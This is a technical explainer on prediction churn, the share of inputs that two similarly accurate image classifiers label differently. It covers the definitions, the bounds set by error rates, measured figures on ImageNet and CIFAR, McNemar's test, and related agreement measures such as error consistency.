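# Prediction churn: why image classifiers with similar accuracy label many images differently

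## What an image classifier outputs and what prediction churn counts

Prediction churn is the share of inputs to which two trained models give different labels. It can be large even between models of equal accuracy. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained one network ten times on the ImageNet photographs. Every run was about 76% accurate, yet two runs gave different labels to about 15% of the test images on average.

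The ten networks had the same design and the same training images. Only the random choices during training differed.

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each number is from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns one label from a fixed list of classes.

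An image classifier computes a score for every class on its list before it outputs a label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows the simplest version, with a greyscale image of 2 by 2 pixels and three classes: cat, chicken and dog. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, plus a constant, and its score is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus that constant. This example has 15 adjustable numbers in all. A modern network has millions and uses many layers of calculation to turn pixels into scores, but it still produces one score per class.

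A function called softmax then turns the scores into class probabilities. If $o_i$ is the score of class $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose the scores for a picture are 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and −1.0 for chicken. The probabilities are then 53.5%, 43.8% and 2.7%. The classifier's answer, called its top-1 label, is the class with the largest probability, here "cat".

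That last step discards much of the information in the probabilities. If the first two scores were swapped, so that dog got 2.0 and cat 1.8, the label would become "dog", although no class's probability would change by as much as ten percentage points. A network that puts 99% on cat, however, has the same top-1 label as the one that puts 53.5% on it. Churn compares only top-1 labels, so it includes the change from cat to dog but not the larger difference between 53.5% and 99%.

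### Test sets and accuracy

A network with enough weights can fit its training images almost perfectly, even with randomly shuffled labels, so good performance on those images is little evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. Researchers therefore hold back a test set of labelled images that they don't use for training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which the top-1 label matches the recorded one, and top-1 error is the remaining share. Papers on ImageNet often report a more lenient figure too. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), for instance, gives the top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the recorded class is not among the five with the highest predicted probabilities.

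Much of the evidence on churn in image networks comes from three datasets. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both containing 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 has broad classes, such as airplane, cat, ship and truck, while CIFAR-100 has narrower ones, including five kinds of tree. The third, ImageNet, is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that nearly everyone uses, which has photographs from Flickr and other search engines in 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds.

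| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 (1,000 per class) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 (100 per class) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 "validation" images (50 per class), plus 100,000 with secret labels |

The organisers of the ImageNet competition did not release the labels of the official test images, so researchers usually test on the 50,000 validation images instead. One percentage point is then 500 images, compared with 100 on either CIFAR test set. A churn of 15% on ImageNet means two networks label about 7,500 images differently.

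A prediction counts as correct if it matches the image's recorded label, but that label is not always the only reasonable answer. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found only five annotation errors. But the annotators' task was to confirm that a given object was in the image, and each image has one label even if it shows several objects. If two networks name different objects that are both in the image, the scoring will mark one of them wrong.

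### Training, and where chance comes in

Training is the search for weights with a low loss, a number that measures how bad the current weights are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded class. For the picture above, the loss is −ln 0.535 ≈ 0.63 if the recorded class is cat and −ln 0.438 ≈ 0.83 if it is dog.

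The standard method for bringing the loss down is stochastic gradient descent. *Dive into Deep Learning* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Give every weight a starting value, typically a random one.
2. Draw a small random batch of training images (32 to 256 is a common size).
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on that batch, which shows for each weight whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
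4. Move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then go back to step 2.

In symbols, with weights $w$, batch $B$, step size $\eta$ and loss $l_i$ on image $i$, each update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_w\, l_i(w)$$

A full training passes through the whole training set many times.

The starting weights in step 1 and the order of the images in step 2 are random. Bhojanapalli and colleagues list two more sources of randomness. Many recipes randomly alter the images during training, for instance by cropping or mirroring them, and some hardware does not carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way every time. Apart from the hardware variation, the random choices come from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same choices. A run is one complete training. Two runs of the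 same recipe have the same network design, training data and settings, and differ only in these random choices.

A deep network has many sets of weights that predict accurately, and the random choices made in training determine which of these a run reaches. The loss measures only how well the predictions fit the recorded labels of the training images, so it doesn't reward two runs for giving new images the same labels. In some simpler models, the random choices have little effect on the final result. Linear regression, for example, has one best set of weights (as long as no input is redundant), and gradient descent approaches it from any starting point.

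### The definition, and a test set of ten images

Write $\hat{y}_1(x)$ and $\hat{y}_2(x)$ for the top-1 labels that two models give to an input $x$. Bhojanapalli and colleagues define the churn between the models as the probability that these differ on a randomly drawn input:

$$\text{Churn} = P_x\left[\hat{y}_1(x) \neq \hat{y}_2(x)\right]$$

In practice one has a finite test set of $n$ images and counts. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write the definition in that form, as a proportion of a sample:

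$$\text{Churn} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_1(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_2(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The true label appears nowhere in either formula. Anyone with two models and a pile of unlabelled images can measure churn, which is not so for accuracy.

Here is an invented test set of ten images, with three models that are each right on eight of them. Errors are in bold.

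| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | ship | ship | ship | ship |
| Model A | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | ship | ship | **cat** | **dog** |
| Model B | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | ship | ship | **cat** | **dog** |
| Model C | **dog** | **dog** | cat | dog | dog | dog | ship | ship | ship | ship |

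All three models are 80% accurate, so the accuracy gap between any two is zero. Models A and B make identical errors, so their churn is 0 out of 10. Models A and C have no errors in common. They label images 1, 2, 9 and 10 differently, so their churn is 4 out of 10, or 40%. These are the lowest and highest churn possible for two models with a 20% error rate. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) points out that two trainings of a network could in principle disagree on any share of inputs from zero to twice the error rate.

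Two models make identical errors only if they give the same wrong labels to the same images. If B instead labeled image 9 a dog and image 10 a cat, it would be wrong on exactly the same images as A, but its churn with A would be 20%.

### Where the measure and the word come from

Prediction churn is unrelated to customer churn, an older business term for the loss of subscribers. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) is one of the papers that deal with customer churn.

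The measure is older than its present name. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation* (2004), called it disagreement and wanted it for a practical purpose: to estimate a classifier's error without labelled test data. They split a labelled training set in half, trained one model on each half, and counted how often the two differed on unlabelled examples. Their setting had two classes, which makes the mathematics short. Let $e_x$ be the probability that a freshly trained model gets input $x$ wrong. With two classes, two independently trained models disagree on $x$ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$. Averaging over inputs gives the disagreement rate $d$ in terms of the average error $e$:

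$$d = 2\left(e - E[e_x^2]\right)$$

Because the average of a square is never below the square of the average, it follows that

$$e \geq \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A disagreement rate of 10%, for example, implies an average error of at least 5.3%. Disagreement gives no useful upper bound on error, because a learner that always outputs the same label never disagrees with itself, however often it is wrong. In the experiments, mostly on text and tabular data, the estimate was too low under ordinary conditions. It did better in active learning, where the training examples are chosen to be hard and the usual method, testing on held-back parts of the training data, greatly overstated the error.

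The word "churn" came from Google twelve years later, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues were concerned with a different problem, that of products whose model is repeatedly updated as engineers add data and features. Ideally each new version would change only the answers that the old one got wrong. In practice many other answers change too, some for the better and about as many for the worse. The abstract calls these offsetting changes "churn", but the paper's formal definition counts every changed prediction, including improvements. The offsetting changes are then called "unnecessary churn".

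They gave two reasons to want less of it. Changes without a benefit disorient users and disrupt other software that relies on the model's output. Such changes also make progress hard to verify. If a small change to the model affects 0.1% of a test set of 10,000 examples, only ten predictions differ, and at least nine of them must be improvements to show that the new version is better at the usual 5% significance level. Engineers therefore often run both versions on a huge unlabelled collection and pay people to label only the examples on which they differ. With 1,000 such examples, 527 improvements are enough. But offsetting changes bring the true ratio of improvements to losses closer to even, so more labels are needed to detect a difference.

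Cormier and colleagues also worked with two classes, and none of their three test datasets consisted of images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, also at Google, then extended the definition to any number of classes and measured the churn of image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and two other image collections. They credit the 2016 paper with the term and note that Madani and colleagues had used the same quantity under the name "disagreement".

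They also measured churn between two runs of the same training recipe, rather than between two versions of a product. Some churn between versions is intended, because a better model has to change some answers. When the recipe stays the same, nobody has tried to improve the model, so any churn is due to chance. Their example is a model for detecting a disease, where a patient's result should not depend on the random numbers used in training.

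Both senses are still in use. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the term for prediction changes after a model update, which may flip outcomes for people such as loan applicants and patients. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) adds a comparison between models trained on separate random resamples of the same data. On nine chemistry benchmarks, pairs of such models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they classified 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules differently. Part of this disagreement comes from the difference in training data, so it is not directly comparable with the 15% on ImageNet, where every run used the same training images.

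## What an accuracy gap says about the number of differing predictions

Two models whose accuracies differ by five percentage points must label at least 5% of the test images differently. They can differ on many more, because the accuracy gap measures only how far the mistakes the more accurate model corrects outnumber the new ones it makes.

### Five groups of images

When a first and a second model classify the same labelled test set, each image falls into exactly one of five groups. Each letter stands for one group's share of the test set.

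| Group | First model | Second model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | $R$ |
| Positive flip | wrong | right | $P$ |
| Negative flip | right | wrong | $N$ |
| Wrong-to-wrong change | wrong | wrong, with a different label | $W$ |
| Same wrong label | wrong | wrong, with the same label | $S$ |

The first model's accuracy is $R + N$ and the second's is $R + P$. Subtracting one from the other removes $R$. The labels differ in the three middle groups, so

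$$\text{Accuracy gap} = P - N, \qquad \text{Churn} = P + N + W$$

A positive and a negative flip cancel out in the accuracy gap, but both count towards churn. Wrong-to-wrong changes also count towards churn but don't affect the gap. In the ten-image example above, the churn between models A and C consists of two negative flips (images 1 and 2) and two positive flips (images 9 and 10).

With only two classes, each image has just one wrong label, so $W$ is zero and churn equals the correctness disagreement, $P + N$. *RAMP* (2026), which compares ways of reading yes/no answers from models that handle both images and text, uses this special case and splits each accuracy difference into the same two kinds of flip. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each image has 999 wrong labels, so $W$ can be large.

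### The lowest and highest possible churn

The sum $P + N + W$ can't be smaller than the difference between $P$ and $N$, so churn is at least the size of the accuracy gap. For the upper limit, write the two error rates as $e_1 = P + W + S$ and $e_2 = N + W + S$. Adding them gives

$$e_1 + e_2 = (P + N + W) + W + 2S$$

The bracket is the churn, and the other terms are never negative. Together the two limits are

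$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\leq\; \text{Churn} \;\leq\; e_1 + e_2$$

Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove the upper limit and note that Madani and colleagues had a similar result in 2004. Churn reaches this limit only if the models never misclassify the same image. It reaches the lower limit only if one model is correct on every image the other gets right, and the two models give the same wrong label whenever both are wrong.

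Cormier and colleagues illustrate the range of possible churn with a model A that is 90% accurate and a model B that is 91% accurate. Churn is lowest, at 1%, if B keeps all of A's correct answers and corrects A's mistakes on another 1% of the images. It is highest, at 19%, if B corrects all of A's mistakes (10% of the images) and makes new ones on another 9%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the same example. With more than two classes, churn is 1% only if A and B also give the same wrong labels to the 9% of images that both get wrong. If all those labels differed, churn would be 10% even with no negative flips (images that A gets right and B gets wrong).

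Cormier and colleagues estimate that engineers need to label only ten differences in the best case to show that B is better, but almost 1,000 in the worst. The worst-case estimate is optimistic because only 10 in 19 differences are improvements in that case. A thousand differences would contain about 526 improvements on average, just short of the 527 needed, so the chance of success is roughly one half. By a normal approximation, a 95% chance requires about 3,900 labels.

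The upper limit restricts churn more when the error rates are lower. Two models that are both 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the images. At 76% accuracy, which is typical of the ImageNet networks in the 2021 measurements, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 48%.

### Where real pairs of runs fall

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks with the same recipe on each of five datasets. Besides the three described earlier, they used iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals sorted by species, and SVHN, which has digits from photographs of house numbers. Most of the networks were ResNets, a family of designs with shortcut connections between layers (the number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers). For SVHN they used LeNet5, a much smaller and older design. These are their figures for ordinary training, without any attempt to reduce churn:

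| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Churn | Churn among correctly classified images | Churn among wrongly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.97% | 5.72% | 2.62% | 53.82% |
| SVHN, LeNet5 | 87.16% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.39% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-v2-50 | 76% | 15.22% | 5.87% | 44.77% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.26% | 26.77% | 11.42% | 68.77% |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-v2-50 | 60.97% | 26.99% | 9.45% | 54.28% |

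Churn was between about a third and just over half of the maximum that the error rates allow, and accuracy did not predict it well. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks were within three points of each other in accuracy, yet churn was 15% for ImageNet and 27% for CIFAR-100. The iNaturalist networks were twelve points less accurate than the CIFAR-100 networks but had almost the same churn. The table can't show what causes these differences, because both the data and the networks vary from row to row. The results fit the paper's conclusion that one has to measure churn separately because accuracy does not determine it.

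The last two columns are enough to estimate the size of all five groups. Bhojanapalli and colleagues don't publish this split, so the figures here are calculated from their averages. On ImageNet, a run is right on 76% of the images, and a second run gives a different label to 5.87% of those. Every such change is a negative flip, so negative flips make up 0.76 × 5.87% = 4.46% of the test set. Two runs of one recipe are interchangeable, so positive flips must make up another 4.46% on average. The first run is wrong on the remaining 24% of the images, and the second gives a different label to 44.77% of these, or 10.74% of the test set. Positive flips account for 4.46 points of that, and wrong-to-wrong changes for the other 6.28. The three kinds of change add up to 15.2%, which matches the measured churn.

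The same steps give the split for the other datasets, in per cent of the test set (rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding):

| Dataset | Both right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Wrong-to-wrong changes | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| SVHN | 82.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet | 71.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
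| iNaturalist | 55.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

Changes from one wrong label to another make up about a seventh of the churn on CIFAR-10, two fifths on ImageNet and more than half on iNaturalist. Counting only flips between right and wrong therefore misses most of the changed labels on iNaturalist. The number of classes is probably part of the reason these shares differ, but not all of it. SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, yet when two runs both misclassify an image, their labels differ about half the time on SVHN and about a fifth of the time on CIFAR-10.

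### Two ResNet-152 networks that "differ on 10.4%"

A published disagreement figure is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it includes images that both models label wrongly but differently. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to update an image classifier without introducing new mistakes. In one example, two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights are both 78.3% accurate but "differ on 10.4%" of the validation images. Assuming equal shares of positive and negative flips, Yan and colleagues put the negative flip rate at 5.2%.

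The assumption of equal shares is safe because equal accuracy implies it, up to rounding. But the negative flip rate is half of 10.4% only if that figure is the correctness disagreement, which counts only flips. If the figure is churn, it also includes changes from one wrong label to another, and the negative flip rate is below 5.2%.

The paper does not state which of the two it is, but its definitions point to correctness disagreement: they class all images that both models get wrong as consistent, whether or not the wrong labels match. A second clue comes from two ResNet-18 networks whose negative flips Yan and colleagues measured directly. With error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, the pair had 6.44% negative flips. To compare pairs of different accuracy, the paper divides the negative flip rate by the rate that would result if the two models' errors were unrelated:

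$$\text{Relative negative flip rate} = \frac{N}{(1 - e_1)\,e_2}$$

This ratio is 30.5% for the ResNet-18 pair. For the ResNet-152 pair, a negative flip rate of 5.2% gives almost the same ratio, 30.6%. If instead two fifths of the 10.4% were wrong-to-wrong changes, as in the ImageNet runs above, the negative flip rate would be about 3.1% and the ratio only 18%. The close match at 5.2% is suggestive but not conclusive, because the ratio varies between recipes and is about 24% for the ImageNet runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

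If the 10.4% counts only the images that exactly one network labels correctly, the churn is higher, because the networks can also choose different wrong labels. Each network is wrong on 21.7% of the images. The other network is right on 5.2 points of that, so both are wrong on 16.5%. In the ImageNet runs above, two networks that were both wrong chose different labels about a third of the time. At that rate, the ResNet-152 pair would differ on another 5.3% of the images, for a total churn of about 16%.

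### Why the gap between two runs is so small

Chance alone can explain why thousands of flips leave almost no gap. Consider an image on which exactly one of two runs is right. Both runs come from the same recipe, so each had the same chance of being the one that is right. The image is like a fair coin toss that adds one to the second model's lead or takes one away. If there are $m$ such images and the tosses are independent, the lead averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$. Divide by the number of test images $n$, and write $d = m/n$ for the correctness disagreement:

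$$\text{Standard deviation of the accuracy gap} \approx \frac{\sqrt{m}}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

On ImageNet, the estimates above give $d$ = 8.9%, or about 4,460 of the 50,000 validation images. The standard deviation of one run's lead over the other is the square root of 4,460, about 67 images or 0.13 percentage points. The average lead, ignoring its sign, is about 50 images, even though the two runs label about 7,600 images differently.

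The contrast is greater on a larger test set. Four times as many images from the same source would produce about four times as many differing labels but only double the typical lead, so churn would stay near 15% while the accuracy gap in percentage points would halve.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives a formula from which the same rule follows. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance of its accuracy is

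$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The accuracy gap between two runs has twice this variance. Exactly one of the two runs is right on image $i$ with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so the doubled sum equals $d/n$. The independence assumption may not hold, though Jordan found it nearly true for long training runs on CIFAR-10.

The accuracies in the 2021 experiments offer a rough check of the rule. For a single run, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.09 points on ImageNet and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, and the ten runs on each dataset had a standard deviation of 0.11. With so few runs, differences of that size mean little. On SVHN, whose standard test set has 26,032 images, the rule predicts 0.14 points, but the observed standard deviation was 0.43. Some of those small networks were probably better than others, not just luckier with the test images.

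### McNemar's test

The coin-toss argument is also the basis of a standard statistical test. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, examined five ways to decide whether one learning method is more accurate than another. For methods too expensive to train more than once, only McNemar's test kept false alarms to an acceptable rate. It uses just the number of positive flips, $n_+$, and of negative flips, $n_-$:

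$$\frac{(|n_+ - n_-| - 1)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

If the two models are equally accurate on the whole population of images, this quantity exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of test sets. The 1 in the numerator corrects for counts being whole numbers. Without it, the square root of the expression is the lead divided by $\sqrt{m}$, the standard deviation from the coin-toss argument. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives an exact version for experiments on matched pairs, in which the number of positive flips, given the total number of flips, follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. Images that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the result, so wrong-to-wrong changes don't either.

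Suppose a new network gets 100 more ImageNet images right than the old one, a gap of 0.2 points. If the gap comes from 2,280 positive and 2,180 negative flips, the test value is 99² / 4,460 = 2.2, which is not significant. The same two accuracies could also result from 250 positive and 150 negative flips. The value is then 99² / 400 = 24.5, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. With about 4,460 flips, the new network would need a lead of about 132 images, or 0.26 points, for the difference to be significant.

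Someone who knows only the two accuracies has to allow for even more uncertainty. Treating them as results from two separate test sets gives a standard deviation of 0.27 points for the gap, about twice the 0.13 points from comparing the networks image by image. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for language models because they reduce the uncertainty, without requiring more test questions, whenever two models tend to get the same questions wrong.

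McNemar's test assumes that the test images are drawn independently from the population of interest. Groups of near-identical photographs violate this assumption, and the real uncertainty is then larger than the test implies. Reusing a test set is also a problem because, as Cormier and colleagues point out, engineers who try many changes on the same examples will eventually see an improvement due to chance.

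The test also treats the two trained networks as fixed. A significant result is evidence that one network is more accurate than the other, which is weaker than evidence that its recipe is better. Dietterich notes that the test does not measure the effects of the choice of training set or of random choices during training, and advises using it to compare methods only if both effects are likely to be small.

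*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of the difference between two models into a part from the choice of test questions and a part from randomness in the models' answers. For two runs of the same image-classifier recipe, the first part is zero because, averaged over seeds, neither run has an advantage on any image. This is why the coin-toss rule, which describes variation over new seeds on the same images, gives the same standard deviation as McNemar's test, which describes variation over new images for the same two networks.

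The match does not hold if a seed makes a network better or worse on many images at once, as may have happened on SVHN. Wang compared pairs of language-model training runs that differed only in their seed. On one set of questions, more of these pairs differed significantly than expected from the test's error rate, and on another set fewer did. A significant gap between one run of an old recipe and one run of a new recipe may therefore be due to the seeds.

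## Measures of disagreement and what each one leaves out

The two ImageNet runs in the previous section differ by 4.5%, 8.9%, 15% or 35%, depending on the measure. Both runs are 76% accurate. Only the first run is right on 4.5% of the images, only the second is right on another 4.5%, and both are wrong but give different labels on 6.3%.

### Churn and its rescaled forms

Churn, which is 15.2% for this pair, gives the same weight to a corrected mistake, a new mistake and a swap of one wrong label for another. It is also hard to compare across accuracy levels, because its maximum depends on the models' error rates. A churn of 15.2% would be nearly the maximum for two models that are each 92% accurate.

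*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, lists several corrections. One divides churn by the error rate of one of the models, which gives 15.2 / 24 = 63% for this pair. The result depends on which model supplies the error rate if the two rates differ. Another gives the position of churn between its lowest and highest possible values:

$$\frac{\text{Churn} - |e_1 - e_2|}{\min(e_1 + e_2,\, 1) - |e_1 - e_2|}$$

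For the ImageNet pair this is 15.2 / 48 = 32%. Both corrections use error rates, so they require true labels.

Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between human raters, can correct churn for chance agreement without true labels. It subtracts the agreement expected if the two models' labels were unrelated. Two unrelated models that used all 1,000 ImageNet labels equally often would agree on only 0.1% of images, so a churn of 15.2% gives a kappa of 1 − 15.2/99.9 = 0.85. With this many classes, kappa is nearly equal to one minus churn.

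All of these measures compare two models at a time. For larger sets, the survey lists two measures. Ambiguity is the share of images on which at least two models differ, and discrepancy is the largest churn between any two models.

### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

Churn could be high merely because many images are near-ties, where a tiny change in the probabilities changes the label. To examine this, Bhojanapalli and colleagues defined surrogate churn, which compares whole probability vectors. If $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities that two models give to class $j$ for an image $x$, it is

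$$\text{SChurn}_\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\, E_x\left[\sum_j \left| \left(\frac{p_j}{\max_k p_k}\right)^{\alpha} - \left(\frac{q_j}{\max_k q_k}\right)^{\alpha} \right|\right]$$

Dividing each probability by the largest one gives the top class a value of 1 and every other class a smaller value. As $\alpha$ grows, the 1 stays the same and the smaller values shrink towards 0. In the limit, barring exact ties, an image contributes 1 if the top classes differ and 0 if they match, so surrogate churn becomes ordinary churn.

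Symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence is another way to compare probabilities:

$$\text{SKL}(p, q) = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is zero if the two vectors are identical and has no upper limit, because the logarithm becomes very large when one model gives a class almost no probability and the other gives it a high probability.

The cat picture from the first section shows how these measures differ. The first model gave 53.5% to cat, 43.8% to dog and 2.7% to chicken. Suppose a second model swaps the figures for cat and dog, and a third gives 99% to cat, 0.8% to dog and 0.2% to chicken.

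| Compared with the first model | Churn | Surrogate churn, α = 1 | Surrogate churn, α = 10 | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model (dog, 53.5%) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Third model (cat, 99%) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 2.07 |

Only the second model counts as different under churn, but the third model is further away under both surrogate churn with α = 1 and the symmetric divergence.

Surrogate churn with α = 1 is 35.0% for the ImageNet runs. This figure isn't a share of images, because small differences across 1,000 classes add up, so a single image can contribute more than 1. Calculating the symmetric divergence requires the predicted probabilities, not just the shares of right and wrong answers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues use this divergence as a training penalty to make two networks' outputs more similar.

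They conclude from the surrogate figures that churn is not merely an effect of picking the top class. The figures do show that the probabilities vary considerably between runs. But they are averages over all images, including the 85% whose label stays the same, so they don't show how many of the changed labels were near-ties. Surrogate churn also depends on how confident the networks are. On iNaturalist, a training penalty that made the networks more confident lowered surrogate churn from 71% to 55%, while churn fell only from 27.0% to 26.8%.

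### Counting flips

The negative flip rate (4.5% here) measures new mistakes, which may matter most to someone replacing one model with another. It ignores all other changes. Yan and colleagues point out that keeping the old model brings the rate to zero, so it means little without the change in accuracy.

The negative flip rate also can't exceed the new model's error rate, so more accurate models tend to have fewer negative flips whether or not their errors overlap. The relative negative flip rate from the previous section corrects for this. For the ImageNet pair it is 4.46 / (0.76 × 24), or about 24%, so the second run makes about a quarter as many new mistakes as a model with unrelated errors would.

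Correctness disagreement, which some authors call error inconsistency, is the share of images that exactly one of the two models labels correctly. For this pair it is 8.9%. The pair's raw agreement, the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, is the remaining 91.1%.

High accuracy alone can produce high raw agreement. If two models are each 95% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so their raw agreement is 90.5%. The ImageNet runs have almost the same raw agreement, even though their errors overlap heavily.

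### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether neural networks and people fail on the same pictures. It applies Cohen's kappa to right and wrong answers instead of class labels. With $c_{obs}$ for the raw agreement and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two accuracies,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

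A value of 0 means that the models are right and wrong together only as often as their accuracies imply, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same images. For the two hypothetical 95% models, kappa is 0. For the ImageNet pair, the expected agreement is 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635, so kappa is (0.911 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.76. (The match with the 76% accuracy is a coincidence.)

This value is also one minus the relative negative flip rate. If both models have error rate $e$, positive and negative flips are equally common, so $c_{obs} = 1 - 2N$, where $N$ is the negative flip rate. The expected agreement is $1 - 2e(1-e)$. Substituting both gives

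$$\kappa = \frac{2e(1-e) - 2N}{2e(1-e)} = 1 - \frac{N}{e(1-e)}$$

The last fraction is the relative negative flip rate. At equal accuracy, reporting both numbers therefore adds nothing.

When models differ in accuracy, the relative negative flip rate and kappa can rank pairs of models differently. The two ResNet-18 runs described earlier have a relative negative flip rate of 30.5% and a kappa of 0.70. When Yan and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a more accurate ResNet-50, the relative rate fell to 27.1%, so by that measure the ResNet-50 is closer to the old network than a second ResNet-18 is. But kappa, calculated from their error rates and flips, also fell, to 0.65, which puts the ResNet-50 further away. This is because kappa also counts positive flips as disagreement, and the ResNet-50 corrects many of the old network's mistakes.

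A high kappa is also weak evidence that two models work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy, since different procedures can produce the same outputs.

### Limits that depend on accuracy

Kappa removes the agreement expected from two models' accuracies, but its possible range still depends on those accuracies. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, start with the extreme cases. If both models are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. If only one is perfect, kappa is always 0, because the raw agreement and the expected agreement both equal the other model's accuracy. A 99% accurate model and a perfect one have a churn of 1%, yet their kappa is the same as for two models with unrelated errors.

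Unequal accuracies also put a ceiling on kappa. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive an upper limit for an accuracy difference $d$:

$$\kappa \leq \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

Kappa can reach this limit only if the two accuracies lie equally far above and below 50%. The true ceiling is lower for most pairs of image classifiers. Suppose a 91% accurate model replaces one of the 76% accurate runs and makes no new mistakes. The formula allows a kappa of up to 0.71, but the actual value is only 0.48. This update has a lower kappa with the old model than a second run of the old recipe would, even though the second run would introduce new mistakes on 4.5% of the images.

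Accuracy also limits how low kappa can go. Two models that are each 76% accurate can't have a kappa below −0.32, which they reach if they never fail on the same image. Kappa can reach −1 only if both models are right exactly half the time.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

Klein and colleagues offer a more concrete interpretation of kappa. In their model, one classifier produces a sequence of right and wrong answers. For each image, a second classifier copies the first one's result with probability $p_{copy}$, and otherwise is right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy as the first. Kappa then equals $p_{copy}$. The two ImageNet runs are as consistent as if one had copied the other's results on 76% of the images and been independent on the rest. Real networks resemble each other because they learn from the same images with the same recipe, not because they copy each other.

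If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copying probability times a correction factor:

$$\kappa = p_{copy} \cdot \frac{2a_1(1-a_1)}{a_1(1-a_2) + a_2(1-a_1)}$$

Here $a_1$ is the accuracy of the model being copied, so the interpretation depends on which model copies the other. In the flawless update, kappa is 0.48, which corresponds to copying on 38% of images if the new model copies the old one, but on 84% if the old model copies the new one.

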